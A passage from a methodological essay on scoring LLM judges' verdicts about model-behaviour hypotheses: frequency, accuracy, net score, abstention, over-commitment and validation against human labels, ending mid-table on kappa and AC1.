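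The correction has to count every hypothesis tested on the held-out items, including unreported ones. A hypothesis that names a model in advance fixes the direction of the effect, so it needs only a one-sided test. Findeis and colleagues test for agreement if a trait's score is positive and for disagreement if it is negative. Picking the side after seeing the result doubles the chance of a false positive, so the threshold should be halved in that case.

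A hypothesis can have a small p-value even if it is right only slightly more often than chance. In the pair with equal net scores, the rare hypothesis was right 50 times out of 50, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion if each verdict is a coin toss. The common one was right 275 times out of 500, an accuracy of only 55%, with a p-value of about 0.014. That is significant as a single test but not after correcting for 40 tests.

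### Intervals across hypotheses

For the 95% intervals in their main figure, Kempf and colleagues calculate each method's mean accuracy over its hypotheses and use how much accuracy differs between hypotheses to set the interval's width. This is reasonable for comparing methods, because it indicates how the mean might change if a method generated a new batch of hypotheses. But the interval does not show how many verdicts each hypothesis had.

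The six printed examples for the Qwen pair have accuracies of 100%, 96.5%, 94.2%, 91.1%, 82.4% and 71.3%. Their mean is 89%, with an interval from 78% to just over 100%. The upper end is impossible, and arises because the method assumes roughly bell-shaped data. The hypothesis with an accuracy of 71.3% can lie outside the interval because the interval is for the mean, not for individual hypotheses. The mean also gives the same weight to a hypothesis with 17 directional verdicts as to one with 413.

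More prompts would narrow each hypothesis's interval, but they would do little to narrow the interval across hypotheses once most of the remaining spread comes from real differences between good and bad hypotheses. A reader deciding whether to believe a particular claim therefore has to look at that claim's counts.

### Accuracy gained by leaving items out

Accuracy excludes zeros, so it can rise without the hypothesis being right about any more items. Suppose "Model A is more polite" gets 130 verdicts of +1 and 70 of -1 on 500 items, for an accuracy of 65%. Sixty of those verdicts were close calls, split evenly between +1 and -1. If the researcher now tells the judge to answer 0 on close calls, the counts fall to 100 and 40, and accuracy rises to 71%, even though the models and the hypothesis are the same. The only sign that the judge is abstaining more is the drop in frequency, from 40%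 to 28%.

Classifiers with a reject option allow the same trade, and studying them is called selective prediction. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs coverage, the share of inputs the classifier accepts, with selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. For a hypothesis, coverage is frequency and selective risk is 1 - accuracy.

A classifier with a confidence score has a curve of risk against coverage, with one point for each confidence threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes this curve as a common way to assess such classifiers. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the error rates on the most confident prediction, the two most confident, the three most confident, and so on. If four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and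 right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. If the wrong prediction comes last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06, though accuracy is 3/4 in both cases.

A hypothesis has only one point, but a researcher can draw a curve for it by sorting its directional verdicts by the probability the judge gave each one. The curve would be informative for the claim about formatting and headings, which has 437 verdicts and an accuracy of 70%. If the hypothesis were nearly always right on the judge's 200 most confident verdicts and right about half the time on the rest, near-ties would probably explain the errors. If accuracy were 70% throughout, the preview version would be the less structured one on many prompts.

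AURC gives a lot of weight to a single confident error, a weakness that also affects small samples of verdicts. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) instead recommends the generalised risk, which divides the number of errors among accepted predictions by the number of all predictions, or n₋/n for a hypothesis. A hypothesis with one +1 and one -1 on 500 items has a selective risk of 50% but a generalised risk of 0.2%. However, a hypothesis that never applies gets a perfect generalised risk of 0.

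Narrowing a hypothesis is often right. If "Model A is more polite" holds only when the user is upset, adding that condition improves the claim as well as its accuracy. But the condition must be added before the held-out test, and it should not depend on how hard the item is to judge. When choosing between two wordings, it also helps to compare their accuracies on the items where both have a directional verdict.

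### Models that decline to answer

A model can have the same effect on accuracy by refusing when the hypothesis can be tested only on responses that contain an answer, such as "when the model states a fact, the fact is correct". A refusal then counts as 0.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use an LLM to grade answers to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know the answer" counts as not attempted, while an answer that names both the right footballer and a wrong one counts as incorrect, even if hedged. For the hypothesis above, these grades correspond to +1, -1 and 0. Accuracy is therefore what Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", and frequency is the share of questions attempted.

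The table adds two models, using rounded figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. All numbers are percentages of questions except "correct given attempted", and the net score is in percentage points.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.6 | -22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | -7.2 |
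| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | -81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | -14.5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | -51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 | -4 |

(For GPT-4o, Wei and colleagues print 38.0 in the "correct given attempted" column, but their other figures give 38.6.)

Claude 3 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o mini, but its accuracy on attempted questions was more than twice as high because it declined three out of four questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had almost the same share of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. A reader would need both columns to work out both facts.

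The simplest protection is to define the trigger by the prompt alone, for example "when the user asks a factual question". The judge must then score a refusal as -1 or give it a separate label. A separate label is better because refusing and being wrong are different behaviours. If the trigger must depend partly on the response, a comparison between two models should at least include their accuracies on the prompts that both answered. Otherwise, a model that refuses hard prompts will look more reliable because it was scored on easier ones.

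In question answering, a model that doesn't attempt a question has missed a chance to be useful, so it makes sense for a benchmark's score to reflect how often this happens. But when a hypothesis about dangerous advice gets a 0 on a translation request, that isn't an error, because the hypothesis doesn't apply. Low frequency is information about the behaviour and the prompts, and shouldn't automatically lower a hypothesis's grade.

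### Combining the rates into one number

People ranking 40 hypotheses still want one number. The available measures differ mainly in how heavily they penalize an error compared with a verdict of 0.

The F-score that Wei and colleagues report is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For a hypothesis it simplifies to

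$$F = \frac{2n_+}{n + n_+ + n_-}$$

They warn that the F-score rewards guessing. One more directional verdict raises F whenever its chance of being right exceeds F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained from guessing whenever its answer had more than about a 19% chance of being right.

A penalty for errors avoids this. Each +1 earns one point, each 0 earns nothing, and each -1 costs λ points, so the average score is

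$$\frac{n_+ - \lambda n_-}{n} = f\,[a - \lambda(1-a)]$$

The score is positive only if accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1, which gives the net score, and 90% when λ = 9. Wei and colleagues admit that the choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary. It can still be sensible if the researcher knows roughly how much harm acting on a false prediction would do and picks λ before seeing the results.

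*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses λ = 1 on 6,000 factual questions and multiplies the result by 100. Partly correct answers count only in the denominator, as ties do for a hypothesis. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest share of correct answers, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score with 36% correct because it gave fewer wrong answers. Its score was only 4.8, and three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Such a model would have come first on the SimpleQA figures above.

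*Feedback Forensics* ranks traits by a measure called strength, which turns out to be the net score under another name. Strength is Cohen's kappa multiplied by relevance. Relevance is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picked one response, so it equals frequency. The formula for kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, which equals the accuracy a, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Findeis and colleagues fix pₑ at 0.5 because the judge sees the responses in random order. Kappa then becomes 2a - 1, and strength becomes f(2a - 1).

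Anyone reimplementing strength should keep pₑ fixed at that 0.5. Kappa is usually calculated by estimating pₑ from how often each side picks each position, which fails when one side is a fixed target model. Suppose the target is always stored as response A, and the judge finds that A shows the trait more in 90% of cases. Observed agreement is 0.9, and estimated chance agreement is also 0.9 because one side always picks A and the other picks it 90% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0 despite a clear difference. When Findeis and colleagues tried this version on their model comparisons, all 400 results were zero or undefined.

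The same measures for the pair with equal net scores and for three real hypotheses are:

| Frequency and accuracy | Share of +1 | F-score | Net score or strength | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, always right | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100%, right 55% of the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | -3.50 |
| Harmful advice (3.4%, 100%) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shorter responses (82.6%, 94.2%) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
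| Formatting and headings (87.4%, 70.0%) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.35 | -1.75 |

Only the hypothesis about shorter responses does well on all four measures. The hypothesis about harmful advice ranks last on three of them, though a safety researcher would most want to see that one.

Findeis and colleagues defend weighting by frequency with an example from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. "Is more offensive" applied to only 70 of 10,000 comparisons. Its kappa with people's choices was 0.74, the highest of any trait, but its frequency-weighted strength was 0.005. "Has more structured formatting" applied to 7,082 comparisons and had a strength of 0.17. They argue that most users learn more about a dataset from widely relevant traits. That is fair for a summary of what people prefer. But a kappa of 0.74 means that people preferred the more offensive response in about 61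 of the 70 cases, too many to plausibly be luck, and someone training a model on this data would want to know that.

Combined scores also don't show why a result is low. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 4 Maverick and found that the one used on Chatbot Arena had a strength of 0.97 for "more verbose" and -0.75 for "more concise". These traits are near-opposites, so we would expect the second score to be about -0.97. When asked about conciseness, the judge may have declined to pick a response more often or picked the "wrong" one more often, and the strength figures are consistent with either explanation.

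For most purposes, filtering works better than a combined score. A researcher can keep the hypotheses that pass the corrected sign test, drop those whose lower bound on accuracy is below a chosen minimum, and sort the rest by frequency. Rare hypotheses deserve a separate look, since sorting by frequency puts them at the bottom of the list whatever behaviour they describe.

### What to report

Percentages reported without counts can leave the number of items unclear. Kempf and colleagues give the hypothesis about factual errors a frequency of 39.1%, but no whole number of items out of 500 comes to 39.1%. The same is true of the 26.5% and 32.7% in their results for the Gemma pair. A total of 499 items would fit all three percentages, so perhaps one item dropped out for some hypotheses. This makes no practical difference here, but printed counts would remove the guesswork and make a larger loss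 of items visible.

A usable report for one hypothesis fits in a small table. This one uses the harmful-advice hypothesis:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The fine-tuned model provides advice that is unethical, dangerous or harmful |
| Verdicts | 17 of +1, 0 of -1, 483 of 0 |
| What the zeros contain | Out of scope, absent from both and tied, not recorded separately |
| Frequency | 3.4% (95% interval 2.0–5.4%) |
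| Accuracy | 100% (95% interval 80–100%) |
| Sign test | p = 0.000008, one-sided; passes a Bonferroni correction for up to about 6,500 hypotheses |
| Prompt set | 500 held-out WildChat prompts, not chosen to bring out any particular behaviour |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparative, one random order, up to ten hypotheses per call |

The net score is optional, because anyone can calculate it from the counts. If the judge has separate labels for ties, unclear items, order-dependent items or refusals, each needs its own count, so that the counts add up to the number of items. The report should also give the number of hypotheses tested, so that readers can apply a stricter correction.

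Besides the dataset's name, readers should know how the researcher sampled the prompts, which languages the prompts are in and what the filters removed, because frequency and accuracy both depend on the prompts.

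## When judges take a side wrongly or wrongly decline to

A "neither" option only helps if the judge uses it at the right times. A judge can use it too little (over-commitment) or too much (over-abstention). The most detailed measurements of both come from fact-checking, where datasets already label claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Taking a side on conflicting evidence

In a preprint, Xu tested whether judges use the AVeriTeC dataset's "conflicting evidence" label. Each judge read a claim with the evidence human annotators had collected, so it always saw evidence for both sides. The prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It listed four situations that call for the label, instructed the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

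The judges often took a side anyway:

| Judge | Took a side on 150 "conflicting" claims | Took a side on 35 "not enough evidence" claims |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models, majority vote | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

For example, the evidence on "face masks cause hypoxia" refutes the claim for healthy people, but includes a caveat that wearing an N95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

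Judges also take a side wrongly when evidence is missing, as the right-hand column shows. On a second, artificially constructed dataset, three of the four single judges did so more often than when evidence conflicted. The ranking also changed, and gpt-oss-120b went from the highest error rate on conflicting claims to the lowest when evidence was missing. A judge that rarely takes a side wrongly on one kind of material may do so often on another.

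Xu then checked whether the judges had simply missed the conflict. Each judge saw the same claim and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts, and had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict on 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. (The other two judges failed validity checks that Xu had fixed in advance, so their answers don't settle the question for them.)

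So these two judges could often identify the conflict but still didn't use the label. The direct question may also have helped them detect something they missed the first time. Either explanation supports asking separately whether a hypothesis applies.

### What the remedies left unsolved

The wording of the prompt made the largest difference. When Xu cut it down to the four labels with a short explanation of each, the single judges took a side on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims. An intermediate version kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce mixed cases, but omitted the list of situations and the examples. This made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, but the error rate rose from 48% to 62% for gpt-oss-120b and from 21% to 47% for Mistral Small 4. Worked examples seem most worth including for open-weight judges.

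The preprint is inconsistent about which prompt produces more wrong "conflicting" labels on one-sided claims. In one passage, these labels are less frequent under the short prompt, and in another, they are less frequent under the full one. The first version fits the other figures better. GPT-5.6 Terra gave such labels to 9% of one-sided claims under the full prompt, and the reported 9-point change would bring that to zero under the short one. If the first version is right, the full prompt prevented 23 to 57 wrong commitments per judge and added 2 to 15 wrong "conflicting" labels, which is still a good tradeoff.

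Xu also tried several ways of filtering the panel's verdicts:

| Rule for taking a side | Took a side on conflicting claims | Right on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| Only if no judge answers "conflicting" | 10.0% | 67% |
| Only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Only if a separate model finds no mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Both of the last two conditions | 6.0% | 56% |

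Every filter removes a larger share of wrong verdicts than of correct ones, but none comes close to removing the errors without losing many correct verdicts too. Voting has the particular weakness that it can't catch errors all the judges share. Of the 27 wrong commitments with a complete set of votes, 14 were unanimous, so no way of counting the votes could have caught them. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted by the other two.

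Confidence is a poor filter for over-commitment because it averaged 0.90 when the judges over-committed and 0.93 when they took the correct side. Token probabilities didn't help either, because the judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict. In a run with gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict always had a probability of at least 0.99998, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens on the 57 claims where the model wrongly took a side.

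The last remedy had the judge list the supporting and refuting evidence before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate fell from 29% to 18%, but the model called 20% of one-sided claims conflicting, up from 9%. It made 17 fewer wrong commitments and 11 more wrong "conflicting" labels. With the same step, gpt-oss-120b made 14 fewer wrong commitments with no increase in wrong "conflicting" labels, while Mistral Small 4 didn't improve. Anyone who adds such a step should therefore count both kinds of error.

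All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not confirm. In a trial round, two reviewers applied the same written rubric to 20 claims. One marked three as conflicting and the other marked two different ones, so some of the judges' answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

The task also differs from judging behaviour, where the judge often only has to notice that a hypothesis is irrelevant. That may well be easier than recognising a conflict, so Xu's percentages are not estimates of how often a judge of behaviour takes a side wrongly, but they are a good reason to measure it, even when the prompt explains the "neither" option at length.

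### Zeros that come from the program

A wrong 0 can also come from other parts of the system. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed 293 claims through an automated fact-checker. Its judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, gave a verdict on each claim and marked which passages supported or refuted it. A program then checked each verdict against four validation rules and changed it to "not enough information" if it failed any of them.

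In 33 cases, the system returned "not enough information" even though the dataset had a definite answer and the judge had received all the evidence the annotators relied on. The judge itself abstained in 15 of these cases, and a rule replaced its verdict in the other 18.

On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, and one rule caused most of the loss. It required an extra check on claims that report what someone said, which it identified by words such as "declared". It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. The extra check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which matched the dataset's label. Without the saved replies, the judge would have appeared to abstain too often.

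In five of the 18 cases, the judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false but gave "supported" as its verdict. A rule caught the mismatch but could only change the verdict to an abstention. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared ten judges, they found 27 replies in which the verdict contradicted the judge's own marks on the passages. In 19 of these, the marks agreed with the dataset's label. It is better to rerun a contradictory reply or label it unclear than to record it as 0.

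The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to reflect a strict standard of proof. For instance, when a film was described as science fiction, the judge didn't accept this as evidence that the film wasn't horror. This reading is tentative, since Claude proposed the categories and no human validated them independently. The split between abstentions by the judge and those by the rules is firmer, but it comes from one small model and from claims that the researchers had also used during development. In the comparison of ten judges, which used an earlier set of rules, the rules accounted for only 85 of 476 abstentions on claims with a definite answer.

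Programs that ask for each verdict in both orders can wrongly record a judge as taking a side or as abstaining, depending on how they handle answers that disagree. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asks judges which of two texts is more relevant to a search query, and counts a preference that flips with the order as a tie. One judge, Gemma, had ties on 43.7% of pairs. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also asks in both orders, but picks a winner at random when the answers disagree. The same pair of conflicting answers would therefore look like an abstention in the first system and a verdict for one side in the second.

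The remedy is to log the verdict at every stage. For each item, the program should save:

- the judge's raw reply and the order in which it saw the responses,
- the label that the parser extracted,
- the verdict after undoing the swap,
- the final verdict, with the name of any rule that changed it.

A few lines of code can then count how many verdicts each rule changed, and in which direction. The log should also name the company that hosted the judge. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims. On 28 of these, the judge took a side on the original service but answered "conflicting" on the other. The reverse happened on 5.

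### Strict prompts that erase real differences

A prompt written to remove a bias can also cause over-abstention. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with citations. They paired answers with the same content and gave one citation-style formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. In the pairs based on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-5.5 picked the formatted answer 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations suppressed this preference.

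Zhao and colleagues also tested the same instructions on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one without citations gave more complete reasoning. Two annotators both preferred that answer in 91 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, judges started to call some of these pairs ties. The judges remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a researcher who tested the new prompt only on such cases would have missed this side effect.

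Using two calls worked better. The first rewrote both answers to remove the citation formatting but keep the reasoning, and the second compared the rewritten versions. Judges then picked the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. For a judge of behaviour, this is safe only if the hypothesis isn't about the feature the rewrite removes.

A judge that scores two responses equally may still be able to tell which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at 3,662 pairs of responses that a judge had scored equally, although one was better by the reference standard. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it took a side on 97.9% of the pairs and was right on 78.5% overall, ranging from 66.3% where the difference was small to 94.1% where it was large. A prompt that made the judge answer "neither" on every close call would lose these correct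 choices. But every pair had a right answer, so the result doesn't show that a judge should take a side when there is none.

### How each error changes the rates

Suppose a hypothesis truly applies to a share f of items and is right on a share a of those. On the other items the correct verdict is 0, but on a share o of them the judge picks a response at random. Half of these picks will match the hypothesis, so they add (1 - f)o/2 to the share of +1 verdicts and the same amount to the share of -1 verdicts. The observed rates are then

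$$\text{frequency} = f + (1-f)o \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{fa + (1-f)o/2}{f + (1-f)o}$$

The extra verdicts cancel out in the net score, which stays at f(2a - 1).

Suppose the judge wrongly abstains on a share u of the items to which the hypothesis applies, regardless of whether the hypothesis was right about them. Frequency falls from f to f(1 - u), accuracy stays at a, and the net score shrinks from f(2a - 1) to (1 - u)f(2a - 1).

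Here is what this does to a hypothesis that applies to 10% of items and is always right:

| Judge | Frequency | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Picks at random on 20% of true zeros | 28% | 68% | 0.10 |
| Misses 20% of applicable items | 8% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Does both | 26% | 65% | 0.08 |
| Always picks the model named in the hypothesis on 20% of true zeros | 28% | 100% | 0.28 |
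| Always picks the other model on 20% of true zeros | 28% | 36% | -0.08 |

When a judge picks sides at random on items where it should abstain, a hypothesis that rarely applies but is reliable when it does looks like one that applies fairly often with mediocre accuracy. The net score stays the same on average but becomes noisier. On 500 items, its standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

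Wrongly taking a side lowers accuracy most for rare hypotheses, because they have the most true zeros. If the judge picked a side at random on 20% of true zeros, accuracy would fall from 100% to 57% for the harmful-advice hypothesis, but only from 94% to 92% for the hypothesis about shorter responses. The harmful-advice hypothesis had no -1 verdicts, which is good evidence that Kempf and colleagues' judge wasn't picking at random here, since even a rate of 1.2% would have produced about three.

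The hypothesis about formatting and headings is much harder to interpret. Its frequency of 87.4% and accuracy of 70.0% could both be correct. But we would see the same figures if the hypothesis applied to 35% of items and was right on all of them, and the judge picked a response at random on 81% of the rest. The net score is 0.35 in both cases. Since the tie-breakers push the judge towards picking a response, the true values could lie anywhere between these two cases.

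Under random over-commitment, the net score depends less on the judge's threshold for answering "neither" than frequency and accuracy do, so it is useful for comparing two judges or two versions of a prompt. If frequency and accuracy change but the net score doesn't, the threshold has probably moved. In the earlier example about politeness, telling the judge to answer 0 on close calls raised accuracy from 65% to 71%, but the net score stayed at 0.12.

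"Random" here means unrelated to which model the hypothesis names. A judge that always picks the first response on true zeros counts as random if the program shuffles the order, but one that prefers citations doesn't if one model cites more sources than the other. If the model named in the hypothesis wins a share q of the extra picks, the net score changes by (1 - f)o(2q - 1). In the example above, q = 0.6 would raise the net score from 0.10 to about 0.14. GPT-5.5's preference for citation formatting could make a hypothesis such as "Model A gives better-supported answers" look right on hundreds of items where the content was the same.

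Over-abstention isn't always spread evenly across items either, and it inflates accuracy if it falls mostly on difficult ones. Accuracy can be misleading on its own. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Gemma was right on 89% of the pairs where its preference didn't flip, but on only 50% of all pairs.

### Recognising the errors and changing the prompt

The rates alone rarely show which error a judge is making, but the verdicts and the judge's reasons often do.

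| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Directional verdicts on prompts that don't meet the trigger | Over-commitment | Ask about the trigger first, and add an irrelevant item as a worked example of "neither" |
| The reasons describe the responses as equal, but the judge picks one | Over-commitment | Remove the tie-breakers and add a label for ties |
| Doubtful verdicts mostly go to the longer or more polished response | Non-random over-commitment | Tell the judge to ignore that feature, then check that it still detects moderate differences |
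| A text search finds the behaviour much more often than the judge does | Over-abstention | Say that a small but definite difference counts |
| The reasons describe a relevant difference, but the judge answers "neither" | Over-abstention | List the inferences the judge may make, with an example |
| The raw reply picks a response, but the stored verdict is 0 | A rule in the program | Fix the rule and reprocess the saved replies |

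For hypotheses that nearly every item can test, human tie rates are a rough guide to how often a judge should return "neither". According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), people on Chatbot Arena declared a tie in 11.4% of comparisons for the median pair of models, and in 21.1% when the models were closely matched. Those votes were about overall quality, so a judge of formality or politeness may reasonably have a different tie rate. But if it almost never returns "neither" for two similar models, its directional verdicts are worth checking.

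It's best to change one instruction at a time and run the old and new prompts on the same items, taken from the data that produced the hypotheses. Most changes that reduce one error increase the other, and measuring the trade-off requires items with known verdicts.

Which error matters more depends on what the verdicts are for. If the aim is to find rare and dangerous behaviour, some over-commitment is tolerable. Picking at random on 2% of true zeros would add about ten false verdicts to the 17 for harmful advice, and a person could read all 27 in a few minutes. To find the same number of missed cases, they would have to read more than 480 zeros. A researcher who wants to publish an accuracy figure should review the ten extra verdicts before calculating anything, because they would lower the figure from 100% to about 82%.

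## Checking the judge against human labels

A researcher needs items with known correct verdicts to measure over-commitment and over-abstention, and for real model responses, people have to supply those verdicts. A few hundred labels can show whether a hypothesis's figures are believable, if the hypothesis applies to enough of the labelled items.

### Which items to label

If the hypothesis rarely applies, a random sample contains too few useful items, so it's better to sample by the judge's verdict. For the harmful-advice hypothesis, that could mean labelling all 17 items that the judge scored +1 and a random 183 of the 483 that it scored 0. The sample has to include zeros because any cases the judge missed are among them.

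This sample contains far too many directional items, so each label needs a weight equal to the number of items in its group divided by the number labelled. Suppose the annotators confirm 15 of the 17 directional verdicts, change the other two to 0, and find two missed cases among the 183 zeros.

| Judge's verdict | Items | Labelled | Weight | Human label +1 | Estimated +1 in all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
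| +1 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 483 | 183 | 2.64 | 2 | 5.3 |

The hypothesis then applies to about 20.3 items, or 4.1%, and the judge found 15 of them, or 74%. Without the weights, it would seem to have found 15 out of 17, or 88%. The estimate is rough, since finding two cases in 183 is compatible with anything from 2 to about 16 missed cases among all 483 zeros. Labelling more zeros at random narrows this range slowly. It is quicker to put the zeros whose prompts ask for financial, medical or legal advice in a separate group, sample that group more heavily and give it its own weight.

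The number of labels needed depends mainly on how many of the labelled items are applicable. If the judge recognises 85% of the applicable items in a sample, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 94% with 40 such items and from 76% to 91% with 100.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a rule for dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of item. A small pilot, with perhaps ten items of each kind, gives first estimates of the judge's two error rates. The best ratio of non-applicable to applicable items is then roughly

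$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{e_0}{e_1}}$$

where p is the share of items on which the judge gives a directional verdict, e₀ is the share of non-applicable items on which it wrongly does so, and e₁ is the share of applicable items that it misses. With p = 0.33, e₀ = 0.20 and e₁ = 0.15, a budget of 200 should go to about 140 non-applicable and 60 applicable items. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, so this is only a guide. And since nobody knows which items are applicable before labelling them, the researcher has to aim for the ratio by sampling on the judge's verdict.

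The labelled items should be held out, and the prompt should be final before anyone compares the judge's verdicts with the labels. If the prompt is still changing, the labels can be split, as in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which used half of its 300 labelled responses to improve the judge and the other half to measure how good it was.

### Instructing the annotators

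Annotators should see what the judge sees: the prompt, the responses in random order and the hypothesis without model names. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because that would make them more likely to agree with it. They should answer two questions separately, first whether the hypothesis applies and then which response shows the behaviour more, with "equal" and "unclear" available. If they record only a final verdict, nobody can later tell which question two annotators disagreed on.

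The annotators' written rules need the same borderline cases as the judge's prompt, and training helps too. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with people at scoring answers against a reference. Its annotators studied worked examples, then did a pilot of 350 tasks, all of which were checked. They had to reach 80% accuracy before starting on the real data. A team labelling 200 items can't justify a pilot of that size, but 20 or 30 practice items would reveal most misunderstandings.

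At least two people should label each item independently. Kirichenko and colleagues had three annotators, who then discussed every item they had labelled differently and agreed on a final label. This corrects slips but removes evidence that an item was ambiguous, so the original labels are worth keeping. They can also be used to measure how well people agree with one another, and without that measure it's hard to say whether a judge's agreement with them is good.

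### One table of 200 items

Here is an invented result for a hypothesis that applies to one item in five. The 200 items are a random sample, so no weights are needed.

| | Judge: +1 | Judge: 0 | Judge: -1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: +1** | 20 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| **Humans: 0** | 16 | 128 | 16 | 160 |
| **Humans: -1** | 1 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| **Total** | 37 | 134 | 29 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the humans on 20 + 128 + 12 = 160 items, or 80%. A judge that answered 0 every time would agree with them just as often.

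In the table, the judge and the humans both gave a directional verdict on 34 items, and they agreed on the direction for 32 of them (94%). The other 32 of the judge's 66 directional verdicts (48%) were on items where the humans saw nothing to judge. So the judge can usually tell which response shows the behaviour, but it often gives a verdict when there is nothing to compare.

This has an uneven effect on the hypothesis's figures:

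| | Humans | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 20% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Net score | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Frequency is much too high but the net score is right, as is usual with random over-commitment, so validating the judge on net score alone would have missed the problem. Accuracy is only slightly off because the true accuracy was close to 50%.

Applicability and direction therefore have to be checked separately. For applicability, sensitivity is the share of applicable items that the judge recognises (34 of 40, or 85%), and specificity is the share of non-applicable items that it scores 0 (128 of 160, or 80%). For direction, agreement with the human labels is 94%, but the 95% interval is wide, from 80% to 99%, because there are only 34 items. Poor specificity calls for a clearer trigger or fewer tie-breakers, whereas poor agreement on direction would suggest that the description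 of the behaviour is vague.

### Kappa, AC1 and rare labels

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, instead of raw agreement. Chance agreement here depends on how often the humans and the judge used each label:

$$p_e = \frac{24 \times 37 + 160 \times 134 + 16 \times 29}{200^2} = 0.57$$

Kappa is therefore (0.80 - 0.57)/(1 - 0.57), or about 0.54. The judge that always answers 0 gets a kappa of 0, as it should. Kappa is about 0.52 for applicability alone and 0.88 for direction alone, the same contrast as in the percentages.

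On a common scale, any kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", regardless of how hard the task is. Han and colleagues instead compare each judge's kappa with the kappa between people, which averaged 0.80 on their data. This is a better standard, but only if the people labelled the same kind of items as the judge. A kappa of 0.54 would be disappointing for their task but might be good for a hypothesis on which two careful annotators reach only 0.55.

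Kappa also depends heavily on how often the hypothesis applies. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 85% and its specificity at 80%, and only the share of items to which the hypothesis applies changes. The last column is AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed.

| Hypothesis applies to | Agreement on applicability | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
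| 20% of items | 81% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
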